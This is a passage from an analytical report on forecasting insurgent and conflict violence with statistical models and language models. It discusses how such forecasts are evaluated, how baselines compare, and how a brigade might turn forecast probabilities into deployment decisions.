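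The formula also forecasts nearly the same tenth interval wherever a province started. It gives about 25 days after a first interval of 50 days, and about 30 days after a first interval of 400. Johnson and colleagues took the relation between *b* and τ₁ as a sign that insurgents in different provinces were loosely connected, but some of it may come from the fitting, because both numbers are taken from the same fitted line. If a province's early intervals happen to be long, the line starts higher and falls more steeply, so τ₁ and *b* rise together even if the provinces are unconnected.

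A forecast from one interval also depends heavily on luck. If the first two fatal days are 10 days apart, the formula gives a negative *b* and forecasts that the intervals will lengthen. Whether a bomb kills a soldier or only wounds him can completely change the first interval, even if the insurgents are equally capable.

In Iraq the intervals stopped following the curve around the time of the Surge and generally grew longer afterward. Johnson and colleagues located this break in each province from the turning point of a running average, which an analyst can recognize only afterward. They suggest restarting the count when a break occurs. Their Afghan data end in summer 2010, when General David Petraeus took command and the American troop increase there began, so the published fit covers only the period before that change. The actual intervals in Afghanistan had already tended to become longer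 than forecast, and Johnson and colleagues suggest this was because the military was getting better at disrupting attacks.

### Mapping where an armed group may be

Models can also forecast a group's location instead of its next attack. For *Movement of insurgent gangs*, Sriram, Gupta and Parikh (2024) worked with the Indian police to study three armed groups in the state of Jharkhand. The groups belong to the Naxalite insurgency, a communist armed movement that began in 1967. The police usually learn where a group is only when they run into it or it attacks somebody, and they often go more than 20 days without a sighting. The records contained 96 sightings of the three groups over 1,305 days.

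The model places a smooth hill of probability over each past sighting and adds the hills together. In simplified form, the probability at a place *s* is:

Σ *w*ᵢ × *K*(*s* − *s*ᵢ), with *w*ᵢ proportional to e^(−*t*ᵢ/θ)

*K* is the bell-shaped hill, *s*ᵢ is the place of sighting *i*, *t*ᵢ is the number of days since then, and θ controls how quickly old sightings lose weight. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with plausible ranges for θ and the width of the hills and revises them after each sighting. By the end, θ was about 280 days and the width was about 8 kilometers. A sighting 280 days older than another therefore has 37 percent of its weight. The full formula also accounts for days without a sighting, when the group may have moved on, by adding wider hills of about 11 kilometers for one unobserved move, 14 for two, and so on.

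Sriram and colleagues then add a second map, based on rules that police officers already use. It marks densely forested places that are more than 3 kilometers from a police camp and within or near the area formed by the last three sightings. It also marks places within 10 kilometers of any location an informant has named in the last 10 days. The second map counts for half of the forecast when there is a recent tip and for a tenth when there isn't. These shares are judgments, and a reviewer can reasonably ask how often past tips were right.

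To test the map, Sriram and colleagues divided the state into boxes of 2.5 by 2.5 kilometers and ranked them from most to least likely. For each sighting, they went down the list until they reached the box where the group was, and added up the area of all the boxes to that point. This total is the "required area to monitor," and a smaller area means a better forecast. For one group, which had ranged over more than 5,500 square kilometers, the required area was below 1,000 square kilometers in 33 of 48 assessed sightings, below 500 in 19, and over 5,000 in one.

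If police had searched a 5,500-square-kilometer range in random order, they would have found the group within the first 1,000 square kilometers in about 9 of 48 cases, and within the first 500 in about 4. The map clearly does better, though returning to the last known location would be a stricter comparison. The measure also assumes that police search until they find the group, but in practice they have to decide beforehand how much ground to cover. If they had always covered the 500 square kilometers the map ranked highest, the group would have been inside the search area in 40 percent of these cases, and police would still have had to find about a dozen people in an area 22 kilometers across.

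Adding the police map reduced the required area in 58 percent of sightings for the first group and 59 percent for the second, but only 35 percent for the third. The map did poorly without the past sightings but seems useful as an addition to them. The third group had only 17 assessed sightings, too few to tell whether the police knew less about that group or the weaker result was due to chance.

The model assumes that a group will stay near places where people have seen it before, so its forecasts will lag when a group moves to a new forest after a raid. The test also covers only days when somebody reported a sighting. If the police mostly patrol places where a group was seen before, the map will look accurate even if the group spends most of its time elsewhere.

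### News text

Some forecasters search news reports for signs of trouble that wouldn't appear in a list of attacks, such as a failed ceasefire or a threat from a rebel commander. The older method sorts articles into topics, usually 15 to 25, based on which words often appear together, and then forecasts from changes in how much coverage each topic receives. Croicu and von der Maase object that this discards most of what the articles contain. "The army attacked the rebels" and "the rebels attacked the army" contain the same words, so the method treats them as identical.

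The researchers instead use language models, software that learns from large amounts of text how words relate to each other. They first link news reports to pairs of opponents, such as a government and a rebel group, using hand-coded records from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. A small model called ConfliBERT then finds more articles about the same pairs, including articles about nonviolent events. Finally, the researchers train two larger models, DeBERTa and Mistral 7B, to predict from the text whether violence between the two sides will rise, fall or stay level. Working directly from text avoids waiting at least several weeks for coders to prepare the event data.

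Croicu and von der Maase report that this method did better than models that use only past violence when tested on historical events. They tested the 25 pairs of opposing sides that appeared most often in the news, which they believe made the task harder. The method needs news articles to work from, so the bigger worry for a brigade is a small group that reporters seldom mention. Each forecast also covers a whole conflict between two sides, so a brigade could use it to judge whether a rebel group is about to fight harder, but not where.

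When a language model is tested on historical events, its training text may already include the outcomes, so it can appear to forecast them. Researchers call this leakage. The training period in this study ended in December 2021, but Mistral 7B came out in 2023, and the text its developers trained it on may well have included reports of what happened in 2022. A reviewer should compare the model's training cutoff with the dates of the test.

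### Asking a language model for the answer

A staff officer can also ask a general-purpose language model how likely an attack is. The model may output "30 percent," but it generates that number the same way it generates the rest of its text. A developer therefore has to compare many of these forecasts with actual outcomes and, if necessary, adjust them.

Early results on conflict were poor. In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 and Llama-2, both from 2023, to forecast monthly deaths in five countries. Without outside information, GPT-4 was wrong by an average of 513 deaths a month in Sudan and 326 in Somalia. Adding recent news summaries and weekly death counts made both forecasts slightly worse, with average errors of 518 in Sudan and 363 in Somalia. In Israel, the reported error fell by more than half with the extra information,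 but this result is doubtful because the published figures are identical to those for Llama-2 without it, which suggests a copying mistake.

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova 2026) tested whether two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, could predict if deaths over the next 30 days would exceed 130 percent of the recent level, using 660 cases in 22 countries. At first the models received only the name of the country and the dates. Llama answered yes in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language news coverage per violent event, including Myanmar and Somalia. GPT-4o answered no in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and missed all five escalations there, including the one in Israel in October 2023. The models had in effect sorted countries into violent and peaceful ones, which does not help anyone decide when to send troops.

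Nemkova scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of escalations that had a warning. GPT-4o scored 0.333, the same as a rule that always predicts escalation, and Llama scored 0.374. A simple regression on eleven facts about the previous weeks, such as total deaths and whether they were rising, scored 0.402. When Nemkova gave the language models three months of event counts, GPT-4o's score fell to 0.168 and Llama's to 0.252. The comparison with the regression isn't quite even, because the regression used data on recent deaths and the language models were given only the number of events. Still, a developer can't assume that adding incident data to a prompt will improve the answer.

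Asking the model to check its own work may help a little. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B a fuller set of evidence and had it make 14-day forecasts for 310 cases in five countries. A single answer scored 0.278. The best variant scored 0.379. In it, the model first named the main reason for its uncertainty, then took a step chosen for that reason, such as comparing sources one by one if they conflicted. However, most differences between variants were too small to rule out chance.

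Even the best score is only a small improvement on simple baselines. Violence escalated in 65 of the 310 cases (21 percent), so always answering yes would have scored 0.347. The best variant's results imply about 167 warnings, of which 44 (26 percent) were right. Warnings issued at random would have been right about 21 percent of the time.

The stated probabilities were no more useful. Nemkova and Indukuri adjusted the models' confidence levels to fit the outcomes and calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for an escalation, 0 for none). A lower score is better. Every variant scored 0.165 or 0.166, and a forecast of 21 percent in every case would also have scored 0.166.

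These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and results on general questions have improved quickly. *ForecastBench* (2024), a continuing test that avoids leakage by using only questions whose answers nobody knows yet, initially found that language models did worse than superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) later reported that a system built on language models was indistinguishable from superforecasters on a version of the same test. This result is a good reason to test newer models on insurgencies, but it does not show how well they would do, because the test's questions are not specifically about conflict, let alone about bombs in one district.

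The most relevant recent evidence comes from a war between states. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examines the first days of the Middle East conflict that began in February 2026, after the models' training cutoff. The researchers gave the models only the news available at each of 11 points in the crisis and asked 42 questions whose answers could later be checked. The models reasoned more reliably about economic pressure and logistics than about political situations with many actors and unclear signals. Insurgencies also have many actors and unclear signals, and a small armed group gets far less news coverage than a war that halts Qatar's energy production. Li and colleagues did not design the study as a benchmark and do not intend it for military use.

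## Testing whether a forecast is accurate enough to use

A model will produce a forecast for next week even if the pattern it relies on no longer holds. It is easy to misjudge a model's accuracy when comparing its past forecasts with what happened, because attacks are rare and a model that always predicts no attack will usually be right.

### Counting right and wrong warnings

Suppose a model covers 400 districts for one week, and insurgents attack 12 of them. The base rate, or the share of all places and periods in which the event occurs, is 3 percent. The model issues warnings for 28 districts. Nine of the warnings are right, 19 are false alarms, and three attacks come without a warning.

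Recall is the share of attacks that had a warning, here 9 of 12, or 75 percent. Precision is the share of warnings that came true, here 9 of 28, or 32 percent. Accuracy is the share of all forecasts that were right, here 378 of 400, or 94.5 percent, including 369 districts where the model correctly forecast no attack. The table compares the model with three rules that need no software.

| Forecast | Warnings | Attacks caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
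|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 28 | 9 | 19 | 75% | 32% | 94.5% |
| No attack anywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | – | 97% |
| An attack wherever there was one in the past four weeks | 30 | 9 | 21 | 75% | 30% | 94% |
| An attack everywhere | 400 | 12 | 388 | 100% | 3% | 3% |

Never issuing a warning gives the highest accuracy. The model's warnings are still informative, since insurgents attacked 32 percent of the districts with a warning and less than 1 percent of those without one.

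A commander who hears only that the model is "94.5 percent accurate" can work out that it was wrong in 22 districts if he knows that there were 400, but not how many of those errors were missed attacks and how many were false alarms. A model that missed all 12 attacks and raised 8 false alarms would be worthless, but it would be 95 percent accurate, the same as a remarkably good model that caught all 12 and raised 20 false alarms. The commander may also think that 94.5 percent of warnings come true, when about two-thirds of them were false.

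High accuracy can be misleading in published results too. Nemkova and colleagues had GPT-4 classify each month in five countries into one of four categories, such as escalation or stable conflict. Its accuracy was highest in Sudan, at 75 percent. But its average recall across the four categories there was exactly 25 percent, and all its scores for Sudan match those of a forecaster who gives every month the same label. In Ethiopia its accuracy was only 27 percent, but its average recall was 47 percent, so it was distinguishing at least some of the categories.

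An accuracy figure also means little without the length of the forecast period. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* counts 77 countries, or 40 percent, with at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025, so forecasting "no deaths" for every country would have been right about 60 percent of the time for that year. *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* (Chadefaux and Schincariol, 2025) found no recorded deaths in over 85 percent of its country-months, which run from 1989 to 2024, so the same forecast made for each month would have been right that often.

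### Scoring probabilities

Most models give each district a probability of attack, and someone chooses how high it must be to count as a warning. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match the observed frequency of attacks. If a well-calibrated model gives a 30 percent probability on 100 occasions, about 30 attacks should follow.

A forecast must be well calibrated to be useful, but calibration alone is not enough. A forecast of 3 percent for each of the 400 districts would be perfectly calibrated that week and would give a commander no reason to prefer one district to another. An early version of VIEWS, a conflict forecasting system run by researchers in Oslo and Uppsala, had a milder form of this problem. Hegre (2020) reports that its average probability was close to the actual frequency of conflict, but that the system did not separate high-risk from low-risk cases well. The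 developers traced this to a few poor models that counted as much as the good ones in the system's average.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between probability and outcome. Lower is better, and the score improves with both calibration and separation. In the example, a forecast of 3 percent everywhere scores 0.029. If the model had given the 28 districts 32 percent each and the rest 0.8 percent, it would have scored 0.023. With 80 percent for the same 28 districts and zero for the rest, it would have scored 0.039, worse than giving every district 3 percent. Precision and recall are identical in the last two cases because the warnings are the same. A staff that checks only those two measures would miss the exaggeration, even though an officer might well act differently on 80 percent than on 32.

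The area under the precision–recall curve measures how well a model ranks places by risk, regardless of the level chosen to trigger a warning. Suppose the model's ten highest-ranked districts include 6 of the 12 attacks, its top 28 include 9, and its top 200 include all 12. Precision falls from 60 to 32 to 6 percent as recall rises from 50 to 75 to 100 percent. Plotting precision against recall and joining the points gives a curve with an area of roughly 0.46 under it. A random ranking would score about 0.03, the base rate. Mittermaier and Gottwick chose this measure for their West African forecasts because the many correct forecasts of "no violence" don't affect it.

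Developers often report another measure, usually called AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen place with an attack ranks above a randomly chosen place without one. Guessing scores 0.5. A high AUC can make the warnings sound much better than they are. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.95 for the combined VIEWS model, but an average precision (roughly the area under the precision–recall curve) of only 0.28 for the same forecasts. When quiet places vastly outnumber violent ones, false alarms in a small fraction of the quiet places can outnumber the attacks.

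### Later periods, other regions and a baseline

A model can fit its training records almost perfectly by memorizing them. Developers therefore hold back the latest records, train the model on the rest and score its forecasts for the held-back period. Holding back randomly chosen weeks is an inadequate test because a model trained on the first and third weeks of an offensive can fill in the second, whereas a headquarters forecasting the second week would not yet have records from the third.

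Even a test on later data can overstate a model's accuracy if developers repeat it. A team that tries fifty versions of a model on data from 2025 and keeps the best has partly fitted the model to that year. Forecasts published in advance avoid this problem. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares a new model with forecasts that VIEWS had issued before the events, over four half-year periods in 2022 and 2023. The new model also used only data from before each period, but its developers could have known how those years turned out when they designed it. VIEWS was at a further disadvantage because its developers had tuned it for forecasts up to 36 months ahead, and the comparison covered only six. Before accepting that one system beat another, a reviewer should ask whether the developers of either could have known the outcomes and how far ahead each system was designed to forecast.

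Testing a model in other regions helps show whether it will work in new places. If a model trained on eleven provinces does well in a twelfth, an army has some reason to use it in a thirteenth. If it does badly, it may have learned local patterns, such as which roads one group prefers. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that learned to find flooded buildings in satellite images of Houston, which would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia because the landscapes look different.

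A change in the base rate alone can make a system's warnings much less reliable. Suppose the model from the example moves to a calmer region, where insurgents attack 0.3 percent of districts in a week instead of 3 percent. It still catches 75 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of quiet districts, but its precision falls from 32 percent to about 4 percent. A commander who learned to trust the warnings in the first region would be wrong to trust them in the second. American courts have had this problem with a tool that estimates whether defendants will commit violent crimes before trial. *Against Predictive Optimization* reports that its developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, but that some places using the tool have less than a tenth of the rate of violent reoffending in those cases. The tool's risk thresholds are badly wrong in those places, and too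 many people are detained.

Finally, a test needs a baseline, a simple forecast that the model has to beat. "No attack anywhere" is a weak baseline because it is never useful. A stronger one is the rule in the table that expects an attack wherever there was one in the past four weeks, which a soldier could apply by hand with a map. That rule predicted as many attacks as the model did and raised 21 false alarms instead of 19. An army might reasonably decide that avoiding two false alarms that week does not justify the cost of installing the software.

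### How much other data add to past violence

Chadefaux and Schincariol argue that such simple rules are underrated. They forecast monthly deaths one month ahead in about 50 countries, using three random forest models. The first used deaths in each of the previous six months and the total for the previous year. The second also used national income per person, population, type of government and ethnic diversity. The third left out the six monthly figures and relied on the slower-moving variables. The researchers trained the models on data up to the end of 2017, forecast each month of 2018, and then repeated the process until 2024, adding a year of data each time.

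The average error on a logarithmic scale was 0.572 with past violence alone, 0.571 with the other variables added, and 0.742 without the monthly deaths. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual in this field, an error of 0.572 means that forecasts were typically too high or too low by a factor of about 1.8. The third model's result makes the slow-moving variables look more useful than they are, because that model could also use the previous year's deaths, which turned out to be its most important input.

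Chadefaux and Schincariol conclude that forecasts based only on past violence match or beat more complex ones, but their test supports only the narrower claim that a handful of standard national statistics add almost nothing to recent death counts. They did not fit any neural networks, and they say that more detailed data, such as monthly food prices, might do better. They also kept only countries with at least 50 months of recorded deaths, where past violence is most likely to be informative, and they acknowledge this limit.

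The West African test reached a similar result with far more local data. Mittermaier and Gottwick trained their models on data from 2012 to 2019 and forecast the four quarters of 2020. Every version included population density and the brightness of lights at night. Some added environmental data, such as rainfall, soil moisture and lost farmland, and others added data on government, such as trust in local officials and distance from the state's reach. Both additions improved the forecasts when the models left out past violence, and the environmental data helped more. Neither made a real difference once the researchers included past violence. Running the same model twice with different random numbers often changed the score more than adding a group of variables did.

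The study suggests that past violence may already reflect the effects of drought or bad government, so a model that knows where people have fought gains little from data on why. It also advises suspicion of large reported gains from a new kind of data, since the comparison model may have been needlessly poor. That advice is useful to an officer watching a sales demonstration. But the study covers only fights between communities and tests its forecasts on a single year, and insurgents who plan attacks on soldiers may respond to other factors.

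In a third comparison, *The Currents of Conflict* reports that a basic VIEWS model without conflict history had an average precision of 0.049. Adding conflict history raised it to 0.225, and combining all the VIEWS models raised it to 0.277, so past violence accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement. The study's own model used only four measures of past violence in and around each place, and its score was within 0.007 of the combined models' score.

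These studies differ in place, period and method, but in all of them recent violence accounts for most of the forecasts' accuracy. Other information may still be useful to an army, because none of the studies tested informants' tips or intercepted phone calls. Those sources may warn a brigade of an attack on a particular day, which data on rainfall and national income cannot do.

### The VIEWS challenge of 2023/24

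*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes the most careful public comparison of forecasting methods, a contest that the VIEWS team organized. Thirteen teams submitted 24 models to forecast monthly deaths in armed conflicts involving a state, either for every country or for cells about 55 kilometers wide in Africa and the Middle East. Using data up to April 2024, they forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025. Because a single year contains too few wars for a fair comparison, they also submitted forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to the previous October.

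Each forecast was a set of possible death tolls instead of a single figure. The main score, the continuous ranked probability score, extends the Brier score to such forecasts. For every possible number of deaths, it compares the forecast probability of staying at or below that number with what happened, then adds up the squared differences, so lower scores are better. In an example from Hegre and colleagues, a forecast with a 90 percent chance of no deaths and a 10 percent chance of 101 scores 1.01 if nobody dies and 81.81 if 101 people do. A forecast split evenly between no deaths and 120 scores 30 either way. The first forecast scores better on average unless the 101 deaths occur more than about 36 percent of the time. When violence is rare, the score can reward optimistic forecasts, though less crudely than accuracy does.

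The organizers ran several very simple forecasts for comparison. The table gives their average scores for 2018 to 2023. Country scores can't be compared with cell scores, because a country has far more deaths than one cell.

| Simple forecast | Countries | Grid cells |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.84 | 0.45 |
| About the same as the last known month | 158.16 | 2.15 |
| Any of the last 12 months, each equally likely | 49.36 | 0.51 |
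| The last 12 months in the cell and its neighbors | – | 0.45 |
| Random draws from the past 20 years, anywhere | 56.17 | 0.45 |

Repeating the last known month did worst, mainly because of 2023, when it scored 679 for countries against 54 for "no deaths anywhere." The war in Ethiopia probably explains most of this. The forecast for the whole of 2023 repeated October 2022, when the war was extremely deadly, but a ceasefire followed in November. In 2018, 2019 and 2020 the same rule had beaten "no deaths anywhere," so an evaluator whose test stopped in 2020 would have recommended it.

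For grid cells, hardly any forecast beat a forecast of zero. About 99 percent of the monthly figures for cells are zero, compared with 87 percent for countries. The version that includes neighboring cells did slightly better on the contest's two other scores. One measures whether a forecast put enough probability near the true figure, and the other measures whether its stated range was narrow but still contained that figure.

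The strongest simple forecast for countries, which the organizers call "Conflictology," treats each of the last 12 monthly figures as a possible outcome. It takes a few minutes to set up. In February 2025 it was also ahead of all the contestants for both countries and cells, including teams that used neural networks and millions of news articles, according to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that hosts VIEWS. Those standings cover only the first part of the forecast year, and a single new war could have changed them.

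Some years are also much harder to forecast than others. Conflictology's error score for countries was 9 in 2019 and 124 in 2022. The same model will show a much lower error when tested on a calm year than on a violent one, so two systems can be compared only over the same places and dates. Nine of the ten worst country scores for the forecast of no deaths came from Ethiopia and Ukraine. A model could therefore rank first by forecasting two large wars well, and a commander would learn little from that ranking about how well it forecasts attacks by a group that plants two bombs a month.

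The contest covered Colombia and Indonesia only as whole countries, because its grid cells were all in Africa and the Middle East. *The promise and pitfalls of conflict prediction* (Bazzi, Blair, Blattman and colleagues, 2022) covers those two countries. Hegre and colleagues list its forecasts among the many that give a single figure with no measure of uncertainty, which hides the risk of a much worse month.

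### Continued violence and new outbreaks

In the invented week, all 28 of the model's warnings were for districts where an attack had occurred in the past four weeks. The model predicted every attack in those districts and none of the three elsewhere, so its overall recall of 75 percent combined 100 percent recall for continuing violence with zero for new outbreaks. The commander would have most liked a warning about the new outbreaks, since he probably already knew about the continuing violence.

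A model's published accuracy can be high even when it predicts change poorly. *Nonlinear Dynamic Models of Conflict via Multiplexed Interaction Networks* (2019) classed places as in conflict or at peace each year according to whether they had more than 40 violent events. Its model had an average accuracy of 96 percent, mostly because of places that stayed as they were, but it got only 55 percent of the switches between conflict and peace right. The figures for a simple linear regression were 95 and 49 percent.

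A model has nothing to extrapolate from in a place with no recorded violence, and there are few past outbreaks from which it could learn other warning signs. Mueller and Rauh (2022), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, looked for such signs in the topics of more than four million newspaper articles. Mittermaier and Gottwick also think broader data might help in these places, even though adding it did not improve the overall score. That score is an average dominated by thousands of continuing cases, so predicting a few more outbreaks would barely change it.

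The record so far is discouraging. Hegre and colleagues report that in an earlier VIEWS contest to forecast changes in the number of deaths, most models did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change. But some did better, and the best of these were complex models.

A reviewer should ask for separate results for places with and without recent attacks. The second group will have few attacks to test the model against. Three attacks in 370 districts is a base rate of 0.8 percent, and a model that doubled the chance of predicting one would need many months of testing before anyone could tell its skill from luck.

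### Single successes

Some forecasters are more hopeful. The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* describes CAST, a system from ACLED that forecasts organized political violence up to six months ahead. ACLED pays about 150 researchers around the world to record events, and its chief data scientist, Katayoun Kishi, says CAST works well where the data are good. UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use CAST, and the UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service have adopted VIEWS. These organizations could have relied on the news alone, so their continued use of the forecasts suggests that the forecasts help them in some way.

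RAND, an American think tank, completed another system, Integrated Strategic Forecasting, in February 2026. Anthony Vassalo, who heads its work on prediction technology, calls it "the better crystal ball" that policymakers have long wanted. At The Economist's request, the system estimated a 20 percent chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026, which was higher than many experts would have said. The system had no classified intelligence, and nobody had vetted its inputs and outputs, as people normally do for a government client.

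Enthusiasm for these systems exceeds the evidence offered for them. CAST's example is the Brazilian state of Ceará, where criminal factions had been fighting. For July 2023 it forecast two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings, and that is what happened. But even a very good forecaster should not expect to be exactly right very often. Suppose a forecaster knew that Ceará's true monthly averages were 2 battles, 4 attacks on civilians and 0.1 bombings, and that events occurred independently. The most likely figures would still all be right only about 5 percent of the time. In forecasts for a thousand similar places, this forecaster would get about 50 exactly right and at least one figure wrong in the other 950, and any of the 50 could be shown to a journalist as an example.

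The Ceará forecast was also reported without a probability, so its calibration can't be checked. To judge CAST, a reader would need all its forecasts for July 2023, including those for places where it expected two battles and there were twenty, and preferably its forecasts for many other months.

RAND gave the Iranian regime a 20 percent chance of falling by the end of 2026, but a single outcome cannot show whether that probability was right. If the regime survives, a forecast of 5 percent will have a better Brier score, and if it falls, a forecast of 50 percent will. If a calibrated forecaster gives 50 events a 20 percent chance each, about 10 should happen, though anywhere from 5 to 16 would be unremarkable. Outsiders would need dozens of such forecasts with known outcomes to say much about RAND's calibration.

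People can also praise a forecast too early. In another of The Economist's examples, the International Organization for Migration, a UN body, estimated on April 1, 2026, that 304,362 people in Somalia would have to leave home by the end of June because of fighting, drought or floods. By April 20 one of its data scientists thought the figure might be only a few percent off, but more than two months of the forecast period remained.

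Corrado Scognamillo, of the UN Development Programme's crisis-risk unit, told The Economist that his team finds only three public models useful, including CAST and VIEWS, and only where fighting has already begun. He considers every model unreliable for predicting the start of a new conflict. He has no obvious interest in selling or dismissing the systems, and his experience fits the test results.

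### What carries over to a forecast for next week

Based on these studies, a brigade can expect recent attacks to be its most useful input and new outbreaks to be the hardest to forecast. Both findings recur across countries, grid cells, months and quarters, and revenge, supplies and the time it takes to plan an attack plausibly explain them. There is no apparent reason for either finding to reverse over a seven-day window.

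These scores don't show how accurate a forecast would be for a brigade. VIEWS covers peaceful countries as well as war zones, and much of its high AUC comes from telling them apart. A brigade already knows it is in a war zone and needs to know which of twelve violent sectors is the most dangerous. A model that can separate Somalia from Botswana may not help with that. A weekly forecast might also be more accurate than these tests suggest, because violence is most strongly related to what happened just before it. But Chadefaux and Schincariol gave their models the true figures for the previous month, and a headquarters may not yet have last week's reports.

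The target also differs, since VIEWS counts deaths and a convoy commander worries about bombs. The timing and location of a miss matter more to him too. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the contest's design, listed "nearness" among the qualities of a good forecast, meaning some credit for predicting violence that comes slightly early or a short distance away. The published version dropped this quality. If a bomb is 200 meters outside the sector where an attack was forecast, the usual scores count a false alarm in that sector and a missed attack in the neighboring one, even if a patrol sent to the forecast sector would have found the bomb.

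Little direct military evidence is public. Probasco and colleagues cite research that found few adequately validated models of tactics or operations, apart from those based on physics. They also note that forecasters can reliably predict the weather only about a week ahead, even though it follows known physical laws and instruments measure it constantly. Insurgents' behavior doesn't follow such laws and isn't constantly measured, so some uncertainty about it will remain however good the model becomes.

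The brigade can test the model itself by having an analyst save its forecast every Sunday for several months. She doesn't show the forecasts to anyone who moves troops, because a forecast that changes patrols may also change the attacks. Each week she also saves two simple forecasts, one based on the last four weeks and one on each sector's average over the past year. Before the test starts, she writes down what counts as an attack and how to treat a near miss. Afterward she compares the accuracy of all three forecasts over the same weeks, with separate figures for sectors that had been quiet.

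Such a test can find large faults but not small ones. In the invented district, half a year contains about 23 sector-weeks with an attack. If the model predicted 17 of them, its measured recall would be 74 percent, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 52 to 90 percent. If it forecast a 30 percent chance of attack fifty times over a year, between about 9 and 21 attacks would be consistent with good calibration. Clustered attacks would widen both ranges. The analyst could probably tell the commander that the true chance of attack behind those forecasts wasn't 60 percent, but not whether it was 25 or 35 percent.

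## Deciding where to send forces from a set of probabilities

Even with an accurate forecast of a 30 percent chance of attack in the valley, a commander deciding whether to send a platoon also needs to estimate how much damage an attack would do, how much of that damage the platoon would prevent, and the drawbacks of sending it.

### The deployment threshold

Let *p* be the chance of an attack if no extra troops go to a sector, *L* the loss if the attack succeeds, and *C* the cost of the deployment. Let *e* be the share of the loss that the deployment averts, either by stopping the attack or by limiting the damage. Without the platoon, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the brigade pays *C* and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Sending the platoon is the better choice if:

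*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *e* × *L* gives the deployment threshold, the probability above which sending forces is worth the cost:

*p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*)

If moving the platoon costs 1 unit, an attack causes 20 units of loss and the platoon averts a quarter of that loss, the move is worthwhile when the probability of attack exceeds 1 / (0.25 × 20), or 20 percent. At 30 percent, the platoon averts an expected 1.5 units of loss at a cost of 1.

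Weather forecasters use a simpler form of this rule. *Face Recognition* (2024), which uses it to judge when police should switch on facial recognition, gives the example of an aircraft that loads extra fuel so that it can reach another airport if the weather turns bad. The precaution is worthwhile when *C*/*L* is below the chance of bad weather. This version assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss, which is roughly true of the extra fuel but not of a platoon, which can watch a road all night and still miss a bomb. Setting *e* to 1 would lower the threshold in the example to 5 percent, so a commander who assumes that his platoon stops every attack will send it out when the risk is only a quarter of what would justify the move.

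Staff can use the formula without putting a price on a soldier's life, because only the ratio of *C* to *L* matters. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) also relies on this ratio for preventing rare events in general. Someone still has to decide that an attack is about twenty times as bad as a wasted move, and people will disagree. *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) uses the example of deploying peacekeepers to show that the cost of sending them and the cost of continued fighting both vary between governments. A brigade staff that counts only its own casualties in *L* will guard the supply road and leave the market to the police.

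The probability has to be well calibrated, since the rule compares it directly with costs, but it does not have to be very exact. The brigade's test couldn't distinguish a true risk of 25 percent from one of 35 percent, but both are above 20 percent, so the decision is the same. If the true risk is 18 percent and the model estimates 22 percent, the commander will make the wrong choice, but he will lose only a tenth of a unit on average.

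A reviewer should ask where a warning threshold came from. For one of its tests, *The Currents of Conflict* used 6 percent because that produced about as many predicted conflicts as there were in the last month of training data. This is a reasonable way to test a model, but using it to decide where to move soldiers would ignore the drawbacks and benefits of moving them.

### When the riskiest district is the wrong choice

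Suppose the commander can reinforce one of two districts, with *C* at 1 and *L* at 20 in both. District A has a 40 percent chance of attack, but it is open country with dozens of tracks, so an extra platoon would avert only a tenth of the loss. District B has a 15 percent chance of attack, and every vehicle there must cross a single bridge, so a platoon guarding the bridge would avert half the loss.

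In District A the platoon averts 0.40 × 0.1 × 20, or 0.8 units, which is less than the cost of deploying it. In District B it averts 0.15 × 0.5 × 20, or 1.5 units. Deployment is therefore justified only in District B, although an attack there is less than half as likely. The probability of an attack would have to reach 50 percent to justify deployment in District A, compared with 10 percent in District B.

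A risk map would show A in the darker color, and a commander who sends troops to B will probably have to explain himself if the attack comes in A. He could explain the decision better if the staff had also mapped the expected loss averted in each district. If A remains too dangerous to leave alone, the calculation is a reason to look for a measure that works better there than a platoon, such as closing some of the tracks.

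### What added troops do to violence

The forecast gives the commander *p* but not *e*. To know *e*, he would have to compare the same week with and without the platoon, and he can see only one. Comparing places with and without troops is no substitute, because commanders send troops where they expect trouble.

UN peacekeeping shows how strong this pattern is. In *Being Present Where It Counts*, Hultman and Corsant-Colat (2025) divided African countries with UN missions into squares of about 55 by 55 kilometers and tracked each square monthly from 2012 to 2022. They found 398 cases in which a mission opened a base or added troops to an existing one. The more civilians armed groups had killed in a square, the more likely the mission was to reinforce it. A simple comparison of reinforced squares with the rest could therefore suggest that peacekeepers attract killings, even if they don't.

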